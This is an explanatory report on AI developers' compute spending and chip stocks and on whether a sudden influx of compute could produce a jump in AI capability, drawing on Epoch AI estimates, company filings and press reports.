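# AI compute spending and whether a sudden influx of compute could cause a jump in capability

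## What compute is and why a sudden influx might matter

Compute is the computing power that artificial intelligence (AI) developers use to build and run their systems. It comes mostly from AI chips, specialized processors that companies install in data centers by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Five leading developers have an especially large share: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta (which owns Facebook), and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). In recent years, their compute has multiplied and their systems have become much more capable.

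An influx is a rise in one developer's compute much faster than its previous trend. It could follow from a large fundraising round, a fall in chip prices, a deal to rent a competitor's data center or the end of a legal limit on training. If capability rose as soon as compute did, AI could make several years' worth of ordinary progress in a short time. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that such a burst would be worse for safety than the same progress spread out, because governments, standard-setters and auditors prepare better when progress is smooth.

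### Units of compute

The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The research institute Epoch AI uses a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for training, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² in a year at full speed. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, put the price of an H100 at roughly $30,000.

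In practice chips fall well short of full speed, since they wait for data, for one another and for engineers to restart failed jobs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn operations into money with a formula that includes utilization, the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

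A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 11 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 47 days) on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and 25 percent utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu treat utilization of 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 as plausible, so the same run could cost between $12 million and $56 million.

Stocks of chips need a different unit, because developers use several makes and generations at once. One H100-equivalent is computing power equal to the peak speed of one H100. For its dataset *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short numbers, without skipping zeros) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit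 can overstate a chip's performance in practice. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for it.

### Experiments, training runs and inference

Developers use compute mainly for experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, researchers try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that the company never releases. A final training run produces the model that customers get. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Experiments and final training runs make up most of a developer's research compute, which is separate from the compute that serves customers.

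A developer pays for a training run once and can then copy the finished model onto as many chips as it likes, but inference uses additional compute for every answer to a customer.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, which relied partly on projections for the last months of the year. One of the final runs from that period, for GPT-4.5, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute. They found 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle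 more often. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

An influx of compute could go to any of these uses, with different effects. A larger final training run directly produces a stronger model. More experiments may lead to better methods, but those gains come later and are less certain. More inference lets a company serve more customers or run a model for longer on each problem. Running a model for longer can partly replace training. In *GATE*, Epoch AI estimates that using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute on a task helps about as much as a tenfold larger training run. This substitution works only within limits, and extra inference cannot make up for a model that is far too weak for the task.

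### Effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with fewer operations. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as accurately as GPT-2, a language model from 2019 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. Suppose a developer quadruples its stock of chips, all of the same kind, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. It can perform four times as many operations, and each operation achieves what three did before, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. With the old algorithms, it would have needed twelve times its original stock of chips to train an equally good model in the same time.

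Both numbers are close to estimated yearly rates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

The algorithmic number is much less certain than the other. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a sixfold gain a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole process of making a model, including refinements after the main training. With a tenfold algorithmic gain, four times the chips would give forty times the effective compute.

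Multiplying compute by a fixed algorithmic gain can also mislead, because the gain can depend on the size of the run. Effective compute also has no meaning without a measure of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) represents the gain as a function f(C), defined so that a run with the new algorithm and C/f(C) operations matches a run with the old algorithm and C operations. If f rises with C, an improvement that saves little on a small run saves a lot on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training improves 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the largest. Simple multiplication could therefore understate the effect of an influx, since a developer that moves to a larger scale may also get more out of algorithms it already has.

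Models have so far improved predictably with compute, in patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Ho and colleagues derive a capability score from many standard tests, and it has risen by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute.

### The argument for a jump

The case that an influx would cause a jump in capability has four premises:

1. Far more compute exists, or can be bought, than any one developer uses.
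2. A developer could bring it to bear quickly.
3. Capability would then rise far above its trend.
4. No smaller steps would come first and use up the gain.

The argument fails if any of its four premises fails. Someone who gives the first premise a 70 percent chance, and each later premise a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the jump only a 24 percent chance.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of those in operation. Epoch AI's later median estimates for the five leading developers total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51 percent of the number in operation.

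The remainder already runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and cloud customers' programs, so a developer that wants it has to outbid somebody. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But the share of compute available for such deals may shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their stock every year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80 percent within five years.

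A developer can also draw on compute it already has. Data centers kept growing while the growth of training runs slowed around the release of GPT-5 in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that this left more compute available relative to the size of a run. A million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The developer could combine that capacity into one run without buying more chips, but it would have to take chips away from paying customers or from the experiments researchers use to learn how to conduct the run.

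How quickly a developer could use new compute is harder to judge. Lead time is the time between deciding to buy compute and being able to use it. It includes the gap between the delivery of chips and their operation, which Epoch AI assumes takes weeks or months, and it can include the construction of a data center. Renting a working data center avoids most of that wait, but a very large training run takes a long time even with the chips in place. AI Impacts asks whether a leading developer could quickly carry out a run of 10²⁸ FLOP without wasting most of the extra compute. At 25 percent utilization, a million H100s would need about fifteen months for it. To finish in three months, a developer would need around five million, roughly three times OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025.

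How far an influx of compute would push capability above the trend depends on how fast effective compute is already growing. If it normally grows twelvefold a year, as in the worked case above, a one-off tenfold increase in chips, all used for training, equals about eleven months of ordinary growth, and a hundredfold increase equals about twenty-two. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the tenfold increase in chips equals only seven and a half months. A discontinuity, meaning an advance well above the extrapolated trend, is usually measured in years of progress, and by that measure a given quantity of chips adds less when algorithms improve faster.

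These calculations also assume that the extra compute is fully productive, and nobody knows whether it would be. AI Impacts describes two extremes. In one, money turns efficiently into training compute and capability depends on training compute alone. In the other, spending on runs much larger than any before adds almost no capability. The group thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not claim to know where. It suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of its size in 2018 with that year's methods. The weaker that model would have been, the more a large run depends on knowledge that extra compute cannot quickly provide.

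The last premise concerns how a developer reaches the larger scale. A developer that grows to sixteen times its old scale through runs two, four and eight times as large gets several modest improvements instead of one large one, and competitors and customers can see them coming. Developers have commercial reasons to scale up gradually, because each better model brings in revenue and investment that pay for the next. They also have a technical reason. AI Impacts expects a 10²⁸ FLOP run to go better for a developer that completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier.

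This last point makes two of the premises hard to satisfy together. If very large runs succeed only after intermediate ones, much of the gain comes earlier, from the intermediate runs. If a developer skips those runs, the large one is more likely to disappoint, and capability may not rise far above trend. The argument is strongest where developers were prevented from taking the intermediate steps, for instance by a legal limit on the size of training runs that ends suddenly, and where experience with large runs turns out to matter little.

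Even if an influx of compute didn't cause a sudden jump in capability, it could still make progress faster. If the compute arrived over two years and developers used it to train a series of larger models, capability would grow faster and might end up about as high as it would after a jump. Progress has probably sped up once already. In their 2025 work on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. They connect the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so an influx of compute was probably not the main cause. Their evidence for the acceleration is also only suggestive, because the same method detected one in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none.

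## What the leading developers spend on compute

Whether a rise in compute counts as an influx depends on how fast the developer's compute was already growing. Most leading developers publish little about this growth. Anthropic became the main exception in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus required before an initial public offering (IPO). In early November it filed an amended version with third-quarter accounts.

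### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. That covers every use of its chips, from serving customers to training new models. Anthropic runs the chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it allocates them, but its accounts are detailed enough to estimate a range for each use's share.

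Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of its compute spending, on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This figure excludes the $2.38 billion spent running Claude for paying customers and an estimated $640 million at most for free access. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives at least $1.20 billion, just over half of compute spending in that period.

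Spending on research and internal use therefore rose about fivefold in a year. Spending on serving paying customers rose only 2.3-fold, although revenue rose 14-fold. More efficient inference probably explains part of this gap, as does a shortage of chips. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it might well have spent more on serving them if more compute had been available.

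These proportions limit how much research compute a developer can gain by reassigning its own chips. If Anthropic had stopped serving all users, paying and free, in the first half of 2026, it would have freed at most $3.02 billion worth of compute and increased its research compute by about half. A tenfold increase would have required compute from outside the company.

The bill also rose steeply within the year. In the second quarter Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion, or $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, so its compute cost about $5.6 billion. That leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* gives $10 billion for the third quarter. That agrees with the nine-month figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, where compute expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which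 implies a nine-month bill of about $18.8 billion, including $9.8 billion in the third quarter. The bill for the third quarter of 2025 was about $2 billion.

Part of the latest rise in spending came from higher prices. Demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. If Anthropic spent all $5 billion in the third quarter, short-term capacity made up half of its compute spending that quarter. Its computing power therefore probably grew more slowly than its spending between the second and third quarters.

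Earlier press reports fit the prospectus reasonably well. Epoch AI cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The prospectus implies that Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion on compute for all uses in the first nine months of that year, and spending was still rising in the last quarter. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more on research and internal use than it reportedly spent on training in all of 2025, although the two categories may not match exactly.

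Auditors normally examine a company's annual accounts and not its interim ones, so the figures for 2026 are best treated as company statements.

### Anthropic's commitments

In its amended prospectus, Anthropic put its spending commitments at $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of them for compute and infrastructure. Only $70 billion of that is due within the next twelve months, and the remaining $825 billion or so is due between then and 2045.

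The $70 billion figure is more useful for judging near-term growth. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute, so the payments it has already promised would raise its spending by about 80 percent. Any further short-term purchases would add to that.

Anthropic's commitments grew much faster than its compute spending. At the end of 2025 it had promised about $55 billion in minimum purchases and signed about $50 billion of leases that had not yet begun. By the end of June 2026 those amounts were $265.6 billion and $321 billion. Minimum purchases have since reached about $314 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The remaining roughly $580 billion of the latest total is presumably mostly leases.

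Borrowed money pays for some of the leased chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes how a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion. Anthropic doesn't have to pay for the chips up front, but it has to keep paying rent.

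Anthropic's compute contracts vary in how firmly they bind it. It cannot leave its Broadcom leases, worth about $161 billion over five years, unless one side defaults. It owes Google about $121 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its agreement with xAI could cost up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once xAI delivers the full capacity. But that agreement is much looser, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore lose or give up a large block of compute within months.

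The $895.4 billion also leaves out some likely spending under agreements with no fixed dollar amounts. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion to the chipmaker AMD. These payments would bring the total above $1 trillion.

Anthropic needs further growth to pay for its compute deals. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to $68 billion a year. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough for the first year's commitments but only about 15 percent of the total. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company that expected tenfold yearly growth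 and got fivefold could go bankrupt. That risk gives developers a reason to buy much less compute than suppliers would sell them.

### OpenAI's accounts and plans

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own IPO in June 2026 and later postponed the listing to 2027, so its accounts became public through journalists. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron (2026) published figures from audited documents, which the Financial Times confirmed. OpenAI's costs rose from $12.48 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025. Research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, and cost of revenue, which includes inference for customers, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion.

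Those categories mix compute with salaries and other expenses. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, an investor in the company and one of its main cloud suppliers, are a closer measure of its compute spending. They totaled $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue.

According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. That is less than its payments to Microsoft alone, even though it also rented from other suppliers. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute, or the press figure may be too low. OpenAI also covered part of its computing costs with credits from Microsoft. Exame's *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026) lists these credits among OpenAI's non-cash expenses, so a count of cash payments would miss them. The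 $16 billion estimate is a reasonable working figure, but actual spending could be a few billion dollars higher.

The division between research and inference is uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI found a roughly even split in 2025, which fits a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute that year, or 56 percent of $16 billion. Of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for either research or cost of revenue, 64 percent went to research. Research's share was plausibly between half and two-thirds, compared with about three-quarters in 2024.

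Net losses are a poor measure of either company's compute spending. OpenAI's loss of about $39 billion in 2025 came largely from an accounting charge tied to the rising value of its investors' rights. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of that to a similar adjustment.

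OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Its compute spending rose about 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, from roughly $6.8 billion, while its computing power quadrupled. Computing power can grow faster than spending because newer chips perform more operations per dollar. Tripling its spending could therefore quadruple OpenAI's computing power again, which is what Epoch AI expects.

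OpenAI forecasts internally that its data center capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts (GW) in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, slightly more slowly than before. OpenAI does not expect to break even until 2030, so it will need outside money for much of this expansion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the losses by arguing that the models keep improving. Investors put in $122 billion early in 2026, enough for less than two and a half years of compute at the rate Brockman described.

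### Experiments and final training runs

Epoch AI found that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. It began with documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September of that year and that journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread the research cost over several years in its books, so the $1 billion was only part of what it spent. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the research figure to $2 billion, which brought the total to $5 billion. If OpenAI used a longer schedule, it spent more than that, and final training runs took an even smaller share.

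For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of models OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to March 2025 cost about $500 million in total. It chose those dates to allow for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 is the biggest source of uncertainty, because Epoch AI had to infer the size of the cluster from satellite images and a third-party estimate. At the top of Epoch AI's ranges, with 100,000 H100s running for 165 days at $3 per GPU-hour, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion.

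The later data from MiniMax and Z.ai agree, although these companies spent only $141 million and $216 million on research compute over the periods Denain and Wu studied. MiniMax's higher share for final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated final-run spending. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls from 22.6 percent to about 12 percent. The 12 percent figure is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also remove the Hailuo experiments from the total.

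Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs, because they can copy methods that others found by experiment. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is correct.

There is less evidence about leading developers after 2024. Anthropic's accounts do not separate experiments from final training runs. OpenAI's research compute almost doubled in 2025, according to the projection above, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so experiments probably still used most of OpenAI's research compute.

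Developers could therefore redirect more compute to final training runs from experiments than from serving customers. If OpenAI had run no experiments in 2024, it could have spent about ten times as much on final runs, a far larger increase than Anthropic could have achieved by cutting off its customers.

### Chips in use at the end of 2025

Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power, because developers pay different prices for different chips. Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, but by Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's stock of chips at the end of the year was 68 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, and it relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are relatively cheap.

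OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into H100-equivalents using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of generations. It estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025. Compute grew faster than power capacity because each H100-equivalent needed roughly 1.9 kilowatts in 2023 and 1.1 kilowatts in 2025.

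The reported spending is consistent with this estimate of OpenAI's stock. If the stock grew at a steady rate through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 7.9 billion chip-hours over the year. At the reported $16 billion, each chip-hour cost about $2, well within the range that Denain and Wu consider plausible. The conversion from power to chips assumes that OpenAI reported the power of its computing equipment alone. If it also counted cooling and other building needs, the true stock could be up to 30 percent smaller.

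Epoch AI had less direct evidence for Anthropic. An internal memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, but the memo came from OpenAI, a competitor. Anthropic used about 500,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's campus in Indiana and rented many more chips elsewhere from Amazon and Google. xAI's total is better established because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centers in Memphis, which together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

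Compute use is hardest to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI can estimate how many chips the parent companies own, but it has to infer how many the laboratories use, so it gives wide ranges for both laboratories. DeepMind's true figure could be higher than OpenAI's, but Epoch AI does not claim to know whether it is.

To produce the ranges, Epoch AI runs its models many times with different assumptions. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that it reports the middle result and leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. The estimates omit some inference outside a developer's control. For instance, when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, the chips do not count toward OpenAI's total. Including them might add around 25 percent.

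The shares of world compute below are based on Epoch AI's range of 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. In the table, "audited" means OpenAI's audited accounts as journalists reported them, and "company statement" means a prospectus, testimony or other disclosure.

| Developer | Item | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | Company statement |
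| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | Serving paying customers, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | Training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | Estimate (Tom's Hardware) |
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Company statement |
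| Anthropic | Commitments due within twelve months | $70 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic | All commitments, to 2045 | $895.4 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Inference compute, 2024 | $1.8 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | Research compute, 2024 | About $5 billion | Estimate from press reports |
| OpenAI | Cloud compute, 2025 | About $16 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | Payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $17.2 billion | Audited |
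| OpenAI | Research and development, including staff, 2025 | $19.18 billion | Audited |
| OpenAI | All costs and expenses, 2025 | $34 billion | Audited |
| OpenAI | Planned compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | Company statement |
| OpenAI | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million); 11–15% of world | Estimate |
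| Google DeepMind | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million); 10–13% of world | Estimate |
| Anthropic | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million); 7–10% of world | Estimate |
| Meta | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million); 6–8% of world | Estimate |
| xAI | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million); 4–5% of world | Estimate |

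### Why capital spending overstates laboratory compute

The companies that own the chips spend much more. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest technology companies have been raising their capital spending (spending on long-lasting assets such as chips and data centers) by about 70 percent a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

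Only part of Google's share of that spending goes to DeepMind. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 4 million were running. It has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. The other half supplies DeepMind and Google's internal systems, such as video recommendation. The cloud half also includes businesses' use of Gemini, Google's main AI model, so some of it counts toward DeepMind's total. Epoch AI's median estimate of DeepMind's compute is about 40 percent of the chips that Google had running.

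Meta has no comparable cloud business, but it uses AI chips to select posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Those systems used about half of its compute, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. Meta then began to favor its AI laboratory and signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Its capital spending therefore includes chips the laboratory does not use and leaves out chips the laboratory rents. The laboratory had an estimated 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 2.3 million that Meta owned.

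The timing of payments makes capital spending look larger too. A company that buys an H100 for $30,000 records the full price as capital spending at purchase, while a developer that rents the same chip at $2 an hour pays about $17,500 in the first year. Adding capital spending and rent together would count some compute twice, since Anthropic's rent helps Google pay for chips that already appear in Google's capital spending.

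A laboratory could get a sudden influx of compute from a parent company that owns more chips than the laboratory uses. If Google gave DeepMind every chip Google had running at the end of 2025, DeepMind's compute would grow about 2.5-fold without any new purchases. Google would have to interrupt its own products and break contracts with cloud customers to do this. If DeepMind's compute normally quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did, the transfer would equal about eight months of ordinary growth.

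## How training compute has grown

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, has a longer public record than any developer's stock of chips. Researchers who know a model's design can count the operations its training required. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the length of the training run and an assumed utilization rate. Either method can be off by a factor of two or three for a single model. Errors of that size matter less for the long-run trend, because training compute has grown by many factors of ten.

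### The measured trend

*AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an early analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published by OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. The series ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition model trained on two graphics chips in less than a week, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used 300,000 times as much compute. Chips improved over that period, but most of the growth came from researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

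A few weeks later, Carey (2018) warned in a guest post for AI Impacts that growth at this rate would quickly make experiments unaffordable. Growth did slow. If it had continued at tenfold a year, the largest training run by May 2020 would have used nearly 400 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, the largest model of that year, used only about 1.5 times as much, according to an analysis cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022).

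Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, compared with Amodei and Hernandez's 15. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. In a separate group of unusually large models, starting in late 2015, it doubled about every ten months. When they limited their data to the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, and treated all models as one group, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. The 2018 estimate was therefore about right for its own period, which began with small experiments and ended with some of the most expensive projects in the field.

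| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | Well-known large runs | 2012–2018 | About 11× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
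| Epoch AI (2026) | Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

In 2024 Epoch AI recommended four to five times a year as the best summary of growth in training compute. Compute for language models as a whole had grown faster, at 9.5 times a year from 2017, but it started far below that of the largest systems, and its growth slowed to about five times a year once it caught up around 2020.

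Epoch AI tested its growth estimate by projecting forward from GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At four to five times a year, training compute would have reached 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's direct estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The test was easy to pass because the growth rate came partly from the models it was meant to predict. Data from before GPT-3 would have supported growth of three to seven times a year, which gives a tenfold range for GPT-4's training compute.

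xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, allows a fairer check. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes it the largest training run known to Epoch AI. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4, 28 months later, so the yearly growth was 25^(12/28), or about 4.0. If the figure for Grok 4 is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the growth was between 3.0 and 5.3 times a year. The check supports Epoch AI's range but cannot distinguish four from five. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, uses five.

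### The factors behind the growth

The compute used in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long the run lasts. Since 2018, according to Epoch AI, the number of chips in the largest runs has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, their speed by 1.41 and the length of the run by 1.53. At these rates, if a developer trained on 10,000 chips for 60 days one year, the next year's run would use 16,900 chips, each 1.41 times as fast, for 92 days. It would perform 3.6 times as many operations (1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53).

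The direct estimate is higher, at a factor of 4.2 a year, because each of the three rates comes from a slightly different set of models. For models where Epoch AI knows all three quantities, their product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer training runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilization may also have improved by about 10 percent a year, but the data is available for only 22 models.

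Growth in training compute can also be split into three factors, because a run's compute equals the price of its hardware, times the speed each dollar buys, times the length of the run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the price of the hardware grows 2.5 times a year, speed per dollar about 1.4 times and run length 1.2 times, which multiply to about 4.1. The close match with the overall growth in compute is partly luck, since the faster growth in run length from Epoch AI's other analysis would give 5.3. Spending on hardware is the largest factor in both versions, and also for notable models since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

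Longer training runs cannot add much more to compute growth. Chips and methods keep improving, so beyond some length a developer does better by starting later and training for less time. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects training runs for the largest language models to reach it around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If run length then stopped growing and the other factors kept their pace, training compute would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 a year instead of 4 to 5. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centers.

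### What a single run costs

The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, but Cottier and colleagues estimate that the training run itself cost only $40 million, because the chips remained useful afterward. They count the value the chips lose during the run, plus electricity. A chip loses about 28 percent of its value each year as better ones come out. By their formula, 90 days of training uses up about $2,400 of a $30,000 chip's value, or $1.10 an hour, before networking and electricity. Renting the chip for the same period at $2 an hour would cost about $4,300. Across the models they studied, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average.

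Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4 times a year between 2016 and 2023, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used rental prices instead, they found almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. When they left out Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate, the rate rose to about three times a year. A later analysis, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), implies growth of 2.8 times a year.

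Newer evidence fits these rates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less. If the Grok 4 figure is comparable with the $40 million for GPT-4, costs grew 3.0 times a year. If it reflects rental prices, GPT-4's cost should be roughly doubled for comparison, which lowers the growth to 2.2 times a year.

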